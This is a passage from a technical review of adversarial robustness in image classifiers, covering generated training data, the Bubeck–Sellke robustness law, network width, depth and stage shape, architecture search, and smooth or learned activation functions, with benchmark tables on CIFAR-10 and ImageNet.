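| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million EDM | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million DDPM | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million EDM | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
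| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

EDM images added three to five points of both clean and robust accuracy in each comparison. A small part of this may come from label smoothing, which added half a point in the tests. On CIFAR-100, the larger network reached 42.67% robust accuracy with 50 million images. The earlier CIFAR-100 record without outside data was 34.64%.

To see what the number of images contributes, Wang and colleagues trained the WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs each time. The middle column gives robust accuracy at the epoch that did best on held-out images:

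| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 85.47% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 87.47% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 89.48% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 90.58% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 90.93% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% |

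Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by nine points without generated images. It disappears at around half a million, and early stopping then makes almost no difference. Beyond a million images the gains are small, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. The length of training also limits the gains. An epoch in these runs is again 50,000 images, of which 35,000 are generated, so 400 epochs use only 14 million generated images and would leave most of a set of 50 million unused.

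Longer training helps when there are enough images. With 20 million images, final robust accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs brought no gain. Much of the benefit of a very large set is therefore that it makes long training worthwhile, but that training requires more computation.

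Wang and colleagues also varied image quality by changing the number of sampling steps, with a million images each time:

| EDM version | Steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With class input | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| With class input | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| With class input | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| With class input | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
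| Without class input | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Using poor generated images instead of good ones lowered robust accuracy by more than five points, but was still better than using none. The differences among the good ones are small but probably not due to chance, since five repeated runs of the 20-step setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. Here too, FID does not fully explain the differences in robust accuracy. The version without a class input had a lower (better) FID than the 10-step version with one, yet gave lower robust accuracy, perhaps because its labels were less reliable. Later studies of scaling laws include image quality as a variable.

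The best share of real images was 30% with one million images generated by EDM and 20% with five million, though in the latter case the advantage was at most 0.2 points. Both figures are for convolutional networks and may not suit transformers.

Strong augmentation no longer helped when training used a million EDM images. Plain cropping and flipping gave 63.35%, IDBH 63.24% and CutMix 62.81%. This fits the view that strong augmentation mainly prevents overfitting, which the generated images had already done. Gowal and colleagues had reported that CutMix and generated images work well together, so the result may depend on the implementation.

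### Where generated images help less

A generator trained on outside photographs can bring in new information, and the benefit of that information is easy to confuse with the benefit of generating images. Gowal and colleagues reported a gain of 5.10 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but their generator was trained on all of ImageNet. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while a million from an EDM trained on ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from the additional photographs.

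On full-size ImageNet, which already has over a million training images, adding five million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%. A smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.18 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues see this as consistent with their theory, in which a smaller network benefits less from imperfect images.

### Getting the same gain from fewer images

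Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using millions of images for a 50,000-image task is inefficient, and several groups have tried to select the useful ones. For their set of one million, Wang and colleagues kept the fifth of five million images that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. Training on the filtered million gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 64.05% for five million unfiltered images. Filtering therefore allowed them to use 80% fewer images with a loss of 0.7 points, but without a test on a random million, nobody can tell how much the choice of images mattered. Confidence may also be the wrong criterion. It favours easy images, but Wang and colleagues think that EDM images help partly because some are hard to classify robustly.

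Sehwag and colleagues kept the generated images that were hardest for their classifier to distinguish from real ones when under attack. Compared with random selection, this improved robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points under one threat model and 0.2 under another. The choice of generator, which made a difference of eight points in their tests, matters far more.

Other work selects which images to train on. *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (2023) picks the most relevant clean and attacked images from each batch and updates the weights using only those. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this did better than choosing at random, mainly in clean accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares ways of removing training images according to their difficulty. Removing the same number from every class gave consistently worse results than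 letting the number vary by class.

### Recent uses of diffusion models

Research from 2025 and 2026 goes beyond producing more images. A diffusion model trains on real images with added noise, but when it generates an image, it works from its own imperfect output at each step. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reduces this mismatch by training the diffusion model itself adversarially, and reports better generated images. Sehwag and colleagues' argument suggests that images closer to the real distribution should also make better training data for robust classifiers, but the 2025 experiments covered only image generation.

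*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. These features are already partly robust, and training the classifier to align its features with them consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets and settings. The diffusion model acts partly as a guide network, so this method changes the training mechanism as well as the data.

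## How do the size and shape of a network affect its robustness?

Gowal and colleagues found that a large network could partly make up for a poor image generator, so the benefit of extra data depends partly on the architecture. Doubling every width in a WideResNet changes only its capacity, while moving channels or blocks from one part of the network to another changes its design, as long as the total capacity stays the same. Researchers measure capacity either by the number of weights or by the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image (*FLOPs*), and the choice of measure can change which design looks better.

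### Small networks fail under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on MNIST digits. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) interpret the results as showing a jump in robust accuracy at around 200,000 weights, from about 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits, to about 90%. After that, robust accuracy rose more slowly, to about 95% at three million weights.

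Mądry and colleagues' explanation was that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than a small network can draw.

### Bubeck and Sellke's law

Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem that gives another reason for using large networks. It concerns a function's *Lipschitz constant*, Lip(*f*), which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If this constant is small, the function is smooth, and no small change to an image can alter the output much. Suppose that a network with *p* parameters trains on *n* examples, each with *d* input values and a label between −1 and 1. With high probability:

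$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\Delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here σ² is the label noise, meaning the variance in the labels that the inputs do not explain, and Δ is how far the training error is below σ². The symbol Ω̃ means "at least this much, up to constant and logarithmic factors".

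A network with about as many parameters as training examples can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √*d*, where *d* is the input dimension (√*d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image). Fitting *n* examples smoothly, with this bound reduced to a constant, takes about *n* × *d* parameters, which is *d* times as many.

The theorem depends on three assumptions. The network's output must change smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters must be bounded. The labels must contain some noise, because a small, smooth network might otherwise fit them perfectly. The inputs must satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of distributions that have it.

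The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from being near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. At least one of these shares must be roughly exp(−*d*/Lip²) or less. About half of the *n* examples have each label, so the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about exp(−*nd*/Lip²). A network with *p* parameters can represent about exp(*p*) meaningfully different functions, and each is another chance to fit the labels. A fit is therefore unlikely unless *p* is at least *nd*/Lip². Solving for Lip gives the law.

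The bound cannot be improved much in general, because a function that places a smooth bump of the right height at each training point fits all the labels with an O(1) Lipschitz constant and needs only *n*(*d* + 1) parameters.

### What the law means for real networks

To compare the law with the MNIST results, Bubeck and Sellke had to guess the *effective dimension* of the digits, which is smaller than the number of pixels because most pixel patterns are not digits. If it is between 15 and 150, the law implies that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. The networks that became robust had between 200,000 and three million. The law's estimate is rough, but better than that of the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives about 60,000.

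Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robustness on ImageNet requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers were then training robustly had 100 million to a billion. They call this discussion highly speculative, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension of the data. They also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters. Their estimate also assumes 14 million training images, whereas robust classifiers usually train on a subset of 1.3 million.

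Several other differences separate the law from robust accuracy:

- The law concerns the fit to training data, while robust accuracy concerns new images.
- It measures changes to an image by their overall Euclidean length, while the usual threat model limits each colour value separately.
- It gives a necessary condition. A network with *n* × *d* parameters can be smooth, but training may not make it so.
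- It does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke see the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments as support for this.

The law also gives little reason to prefer deep networks to wide ones. For a network with *D* layers, the general bound becomes √(*nd*/(*Dp*)), so depth seems to help more than width, but the factor *D* almost disappears if the layers do not amplify their inputs too strongly, which many training methods are designed to ensure anyway. The law still applies to a small network made by training a large one and compressing it, unless the large network is exponentially large.

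Later papers relax the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order √(*n*/*p*) for any distribution on a bounded space. This bound lacks the factor *d*, so the claim that smoothness takes *d* times as many parameters depends on isoperimetry. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and training examples that are not independent.

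### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that training does not automatically make a larger network smoother. They call an image *stable* if no permitted change alters the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A robust image is both stable and correctly classified. They trained WideResNets with 34 layers and different widths on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, whose constant β sets the penalty for unstable predictions. The original TRADES paper used β = 6 for wide networks. Robust accuracy here is under 20-step PGD:

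| Width factor | Clean, β = 6 | Stable, β = 6 | Robust, β = 6 | Best β | Robust, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At β = 6, the wider networks are more accurate but less stable, and increasing the width from 5 to 10 does not improve robustness. With the best β for each width, the same increase improves robustness by 0.8 points. A researcher who tunes β on a small network and reuses it on a large one will therefore underestimate the benefit of capacity.

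Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. For networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order √(width × depth). This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that wider networks are less smooth, but their approximate measurements during training did increase with width. These measurements describe how smooth trained networks actually are, so they do not contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law, which limits how smooth a network of a given size can be.

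Trying six values of β on the widest network took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues' faster method, *width adjusted regularisation*, first finds the best β on a very narrow network and records the ratio between the two parts of the loss at the end of training. It then trains the wide network, raising or lowering β after each batch to keep that ratio. This took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the narrow network, and reached 56.46%.

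This network reached 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network. Part of the difference may come from other settings, since Pang and colleagues reached 53.83% with TRADES on the same architecture by raising weight decay. Wu and colleagues used 500,000 extra images and reached 60.02% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 61.84% with a network twice as wide.

### Shrinking the last stage

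The three groups of blocks in a WideResNet are called *stages*. From one stage to the next, the width and height of the feature maps halve and the number of channels doubles. Doubling the channels gives each block about four times as many weights as a block in the previous stage, so the last stage contains about three quarters of the network's weights.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a standard network's blocks are well distributed across its stages. The standard network, WideResNet-34-10, has five blocks in each of its three stages. They trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust under PGD than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about six percentage points.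 The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and half the weights of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 brought the network down to 17 million weights and raised robust accuracy by about two points. Removing the stage completely lowered it by two points. They then kept these proportions and scaled all the widths together, which isolates the effect of capacity:

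| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Most of the gain comes from the first step. The network with 4 million weights is already more robust than the standard WideResNet-34-10, which has 46 million.

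Huang, Wang and colleagues compared the largest of these networks, WRN-34-R, with a WideResNet-34-12, which has nearly as many weights. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R was more robust by 0.9 points with plain adversarial training, 1.6 with TRADES, 1.3 with MART and 0.6 with robust self-training on extra images. However, WRN-34-R needs about 19 billion operations per image, compared with 10 billion for WideResNet-34-12, because it has more channels in the early stages, where the feature maps are large. Some of its advantage may come from this extra computation.

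They suggest that a smaller last stage helps by making the network smoother. For random weights, they prove an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant that grows with the width of every layer. In their measurements, the effect of width also depended on the layer's position. Only narrowing the last stage improved both smoothness and robustness, while narrowing the first stage did not make the whole network smoother. Narrowing the second stage made the network smoother without improving clean or robust accuracy, so smoothness alone cannot explain which networks do best.

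### Scaling depth and width together

Huang, Wang and colleagues also tried combining their best depths with their best widths, but none of the 25 combinations improved robustness more than narrowing the last stage alone. A different group, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), found an effective combination in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They used TRADES to train 343 WideResNets with different depths and 512 with different widths. The most robust networks for a given amount of computation tended to have blocks in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 across the three stages and width factors in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.

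To balance depth against width, they fixed the number of operations and varied the share

$$r_D=\frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i+\sum W_i}$$

where *D<sub>i</sub>* is the number of blocks in stage *i* and *W<sub>i</sub>* its width factor. Robust accuracy rose until this share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. For a WideResNet-28-10, with four blocks and a width factor of 10 in every stage, the share is 12/(12 + 30) = 0.29. The rule replaces it with a network called WRN-A1, which costs about the same but has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3. Its share is 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. The new network is much deeper and narrower.

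Huang, Lu and colleagues claim that this *compound scaling rule* adds about two points of robust accuracy with about half the parameters. In one comparison, WRN-A1 was 1.8 points more robust than the much larger WideResNet-70-16, with a fourteenth of the weights and an eighth of the operations. Both networks used the same type of block, so the difference comes from their size and shape. But the comparison used a 40-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Training also used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Pang and colleagues gained almost three points with TRADES by raising it to 0.0005. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that weak regularisation may harm wide networks more, so better settings might reduce the narrow network's advantage.

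In the same study, the new shape raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 2.5 points, new blocks raised it by about 3 points, and the two together raised it by at least 3.5 points. The gains overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

### The width-depth ratio

CIFAR-10 networks usually have three stages, but ImageNet networks usually have four. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, therefore looked for a rule that works for any number of stages *n*. They define the width-depth ratio as:

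$$\text{WD ratio}=\frac{W_1/D_1+W_2/D_2+\dots+W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

*W<sub>i</sub>* is now the actual number of channels in the 3 × 3 convolutions of stage *i*. The sum leaves out the last stage because shrinking it improves robustness. A ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, so its ratio is:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\right)=\frac{21.3+32+42.7}{3}=32$$

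To find the best range for the ratio, Peng and colleagues randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. All had roughly the same number of weights as a ResNet-50, about 26 million. They trained each network on ImageNet with a fast single-step method and attacked it with PGD at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. Among the most robust tenth of the networks at each limit, the ratios common to all three groups ran from 7.5 to 13.5.

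Rebuilding the ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels in its four stages gives a ratio of 9 and hardly changes the number of weights. Robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy from 56.05% to 57.85%. These are averages over three training runs, and the differences are far larger than the variation between runs. But the new network also has a much smaller last stage, so the gain does not come from the ratio alone.

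The same formula allows a comparison with the CIFAR-10 designs:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | WD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 60 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 35 |
| WRN-34-R | 5, 5, 5 | 320, 640, 512 | 96 |
| WRN-A1 | 14, 14, 7 | 80, 224, 192 | 11 |

WRN-A1 falls within the range that Peng and colleagues found a year later on a different dataset with a different training method, so either result is less likely to be a quirk of one experiment. WRN-34-R, by contrast, has a small last stage but is even wider for its depth than a standard WideResNet. That may be why, in Huang, Lu and colleagues' tests, WRN-A1 was about as robust as WRN-34-R with only about a quarter of the weights.

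### Searching for robust architectures automatically

*Neural architecture search* leaves the choice of design to an algorithm. As Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A³D*, describe it, most robust versions search for a *cell*, a small group of connected layers that the network repeats many times. For each connection in the cell, the algorithm chooses among eight options, including several types of convolution, two types of pooling, a direct link and no connection at all. The number of cells and their width usually remain a human decision. The search solves two nested problems:

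$$\min_{a}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(a),a\big)+R\big(w^{*}(a),a\big)\qquad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(a)=\arg\min_{w}\ L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(w,a)$$

The inner problem is to train the weights *w* adversarially for a candidate architecture *a*. The outer problem is to choose the architecture that minimizes the loss on held-out images plus a penalty *R* for lack of robustness.

Solving the inner problem from scratch for every candidate would take far too much computation. *Differentiable* search avoids this by putting all the options into one large network, giving each a continuous weight, and alternating between updating these weights and the network's own. At the end, the options with the largest weights form the cell. Computing the penalty can also be slow, because some methods attack every candidate with PGD. AdvRush, a differentiable method by Mok and colleagues, instead bases the penalty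 on the curvature of the loss, which it can compute during the search.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained several of these networks with TRADES and compared them with a standard WideResNet under AutoAttack. They enlarged the AdvRush and RACL networks to roughly the same size as the WideResNet. The last row has both the new shape and the new blocks:

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
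| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% | 26.75% |

On CIFAR-10, only AdvRush beat the standard WideResNet, by 1.2 points, and on CIFAR-100 no searched network beat it by more than half a point. Huang, Lu and colleagues write that their network beats the searched ones by at least 2.5 points, but its lead over AdvRush in this table is 1.5. The searched cells might also do better at the sizes their designers intended.

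A searched network can also benefit from a better shape. When Huang, Wang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a network found by ordinary differentiable search, it shrank from 6.6 to 2.5 million weights, and its robust accuracy under PGD rose from 54.23% to 55.01%. (The AutoAttack results are harder to trust, because the paper lists exactly the same figures for this network and a reshaped DenseNet.)

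### Where the studies agree

Mok and colleagues concluded from their work on AdvRush that an architecture's depth and width have no clear relationship with its robustness. This seems to contradict the scaling rules, but Huang, Lu and colleagues also found no substantial correlation between robustness and *total* depth or width in their 855 networks. How the blocks and channels were distributed among the stages mattered more. Both Huang groups and Peng and colleagues favour a small last stage, and the two later studies also favour deep, narrow networks.

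Total size matters more clearly when the shape stays roughly the same, but the benefit depends on the training. A WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many weights as a WideResNet-28-10. The first row below comes from Huang, Lu and colleagues, and the others from the experiments on augmentation and extra data described earlier:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain |
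|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with basic settings | 51.66% | 52.80% | 1.1 points |
| Cropping and weight averaging | 54.44% | 57.17% | 2.7 points |
| CutMix and weight averaging | 57.50% | 60.07% | 2.6 points |
| Extra photographs | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 points |
| 100 million DDPM images | 63.38% | 66.11% | 2.7 points |

The larger network is also deeper relative to its width, so its shape may account for a small part of each gain. Even so, the added capacity improves robustness more than twice as much with good training as with basic settings.

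The benefit of a network's design seems to shrink as training methods improve and data is added. RobustResNet-A1, which needs about as many operations as a WideResNet-28-10, was 2.8 points more robust with basic TRADES training. Its lead was 1.9 points with CutMix and weight averaging, and 0.9 points with 500,000 extra photographs. The last two comparisons use WideResNet results from other groups, so differences in training may account for part of the decline.

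## Which components inside a network make it easier to train robustly?

RobustResNet-A1's robustness comes from the contents of its blocks as well as its shape. Researchers have changed the activation function after each layer, the first layers that shrink the image, and the arrangement of convolutions inside a block, and have added small modules to finished designs. Most of these changes barely alter the number of weights, so testing them separates the effect of design from that of capacity better than changing depth or width does.

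### Smooth activations

A convolution computes weighted sums, and an *activation function* then transforms each sum. Most networks use *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive inputs.

Adversarial training relies on gradients twice, and the jump can harm both uses. In the inner attack, PGD follows the gradient at the current image, but a small step may push many sums across zero, where a different gradient applies. The outer update has the same problem when the weights move. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) expresses this as a bound for a function *g* that a ReLU network computes, with two nearby settings of the weights:

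$$\|\nabla_\theta g(x,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta g(x,\theta_2)\|\ \le\ L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+D$$

In a smooth network, *D* is zero, so the gradients at the two weight settings become equal as the settings get closer. With ReLU, the gradients can still differ by up to *D*. Adversarial training adds another term, proportional to the attack limit ε, because the attacked images for the two settings can also differ. A smooth activation doesn't remove this term.

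*SiLU*, also called Swish, is a common smooth replacement:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Between −0.01 and 0.01 the slope of SiLU changes by about 0.01, while the slope of ReLU changes by 1.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed *smooth adversarial training*, which replaces ReLU with a smooth function. They reported that it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points, with no extra computation. Peng and colleagues later measured a gain of only 3.48 points for SiLU, one such smooth function, with the same architecture and dataset, so the benefit seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

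### Activations with a learned shape

The network can also learn the shape of its activation. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, first varied the shape by hand in networks trained on clean images, and tested them with weak attacks. Robustness improved when the activation gave positive outputs for negative inputs, and when it bent more sharply near zero, up to a point. They combined the two properties in a function called PSSiLU:

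$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x)=\frac{x\,\big(\sigma(\alpha x)-\beta\big)}{1-\beta}$$

α sets how sharply the function bends. For large positive inputs the output is close to *x*, as with ReLU. For large negative inputs it is close to |*x*|β/(1 − β), so with β = 0.3 an input of −10 gives about 4.3. All layers share α and β, so they add two parameters to the network.

Dai and colleagues used plain adversarial training for every activation and tested with AutoAttack at a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. PSiLU is the version with β fixed at zero:

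| Activation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, 6 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-10, 6 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| PSiLU | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

When trained with generated images, a ResNet-18 with PSSiLU comes within about a point of a WideResNet-28-10 that uses ReLU and has 25 million more weights. Without those images, PSSiLU is no better than ReLU on the ResNet-18, and SiLU does better than both. Dai and colleagues found that learned activations fit the training images more closely but need more data to do well on new images.

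The reason for PSSiLU's advantage is unclear. To limit overfitting, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on β to the loss, and β fell to zero during training, which turned PSSiLU into PSiLU. Yet the networks trained with PSSiLU were still more robust than those trained with PSiLU, by 3.0 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.6 points on the WideResNet. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter helps the network reach a better solution during training. Variation between training runs could also account for part of the difference.

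### How sharply should an activation bend?

On the WideResNet with generated images, SiLU scores four points below ReLU, so smoothness alone is not enough. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They found that activations with low *curvature*, whose slope changes slowly, reduce the difference between training and test robustness. With SiLU, the loss on attacked test images keeps falling during training. The effect also appears with LeakyReLU, which has a kink but a smaller jump in slope than ReLU. Low curvature thus acts as regularisation, which is most useful when the network would otherwise overfit. Generated images already prevent overfitting, so a low-curvature activation may then only limit what the network can fit.

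Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the best curvature directly. They used three families of activations that all approach ReLU as α grows:

$$h_0(x)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad h_1(x)=x\,h_0'(x)=x\,\sigma(\alpha x),\qquad h_2(x)=x\,h_1'(x)$$

The second derivatives of the three families at zero are α/4, α/2 and α respectively. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 50. Families with the same α had different robust accuracies, but those with the same second derivative had nearly the same accuracy as long as that derivative was below 15. Robustness was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-100, and with three training methods, including TRADES and the decoupled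 KL loss.

The comparison below uses a ResNet-18 and a training method called DAJAT, which relies on data augmentation. Robust accuracy is from AutoAttack:

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.36 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
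| *x*σ(14*x*) | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The last activation is SiLU with α raised from 1 to 14, which adds 6.7 points of robust accuracy and nearly five points of clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Their measure is less useful for comparing different kinds of activation. ELU has the highest second derivative of the four standard smooth functions but is the least robust, so the shape away from zero must matter too.

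To explain the best range, they relate the activation to the sharpness of the loss. For a network with one hidden layer and squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden weight *w* is:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}=\big(v\,h'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,h''(z)\,x^2$$

Here *x* is the input that *w* multiplies, *z* is the sum entering the hidden unit, *v* is the unit's output weight, and *f* − *y* is the prediction error. A large *h″* can therefore sharpen the loss landscape, especially while errors are large, as they usually are in adversarial training. Yu and colleagues measured these second derivatives in a ResNet-18 and found the flattest landscapes in the range from 4 to 10. However, they trained the networks for this measurement on clean images, so the result does not directly show what happens in adversarial training.

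### Normalisation and smooth activations

*Batch normalisation* may affect which curvature is best. For each channel, it rescales the values in a batch to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds a learned shift. Leaving out the shift, SiLU turns a normalised value *z* into:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(\gamma z)=\gamma\,\big(z\,\sigma(\gamma z)\big)$$

So γ changes the shape of the activation in the same way as α. Weight decay that shrinks γ brings SiLU closer to a straight line. For ReLU, a positive γ changes only the scale.

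This may explain why Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth activations work well in adversarial training only if weight decay does not apply to the learned parameters of batch normalisation. Even then, the benefit varied with the dataset and training settings, so they kept ReLU in their own design. They also kept ordinary batch normalisation. The best range for the second derivative could also depend on weight decay, and Pang and colleagues found that weight decay settings vary widely between papers.

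### Testing components one at a time on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues changed one component of a ResNet-50 at a time and trained every version on ImageNet with the same fast single-step method. Robust accuracy is under 10-step PGD at a limit of 4/255:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.05% | 30.59% | – |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% | 3.48 points |
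| PSiLU | 56.38% | 33.76% | 3.17 points |
| GELU | 57.48% | 33.12% | 2.53 points |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08% | 33.08% | 2.49 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.83% | 32.64% | 2.05 points |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 32.22% | 1.63 points |
| Wider stem | 57.29% | 32.06% | 1.47 points |
| Stem with separate patches | 55.40% | 31.68% | 1.09 points |
| PReLU | 55.81% | 30.38% | −0.21 points |

Plain SiLU does better here than either learned version, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 results with generated images. PReLU, which learns the slope for negative inputs but keeps the kink at zero, brings no gain.

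The *stem* is the part of the network that first shrinks the image. In a ResNet-50, a 7 × 7 convolution moves across the image two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height. A pooling layer then halves them again by keeping the largest value in each small area. *Postponed downsampling* removes the pooling layer and leaves the second halving to the first residual block. The network can then process finer detail before discarding it, though the larger feature maps require more computation.

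Many transformers instead cut the image into separate patches, although some use convolutional stems. Peng and colleagues tested 4 × 4 patches in the ResNet-50 and then let them overlap. As the distance between neighbouring patches fell from four pixels to one, robust accuracy rose steadily from 31.68% to 33.20%, slightly higher than with postponed downsampling. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels gained 1.47 points but added only about 10,000 weights, so almost none of the gain comes from the network having more weights.

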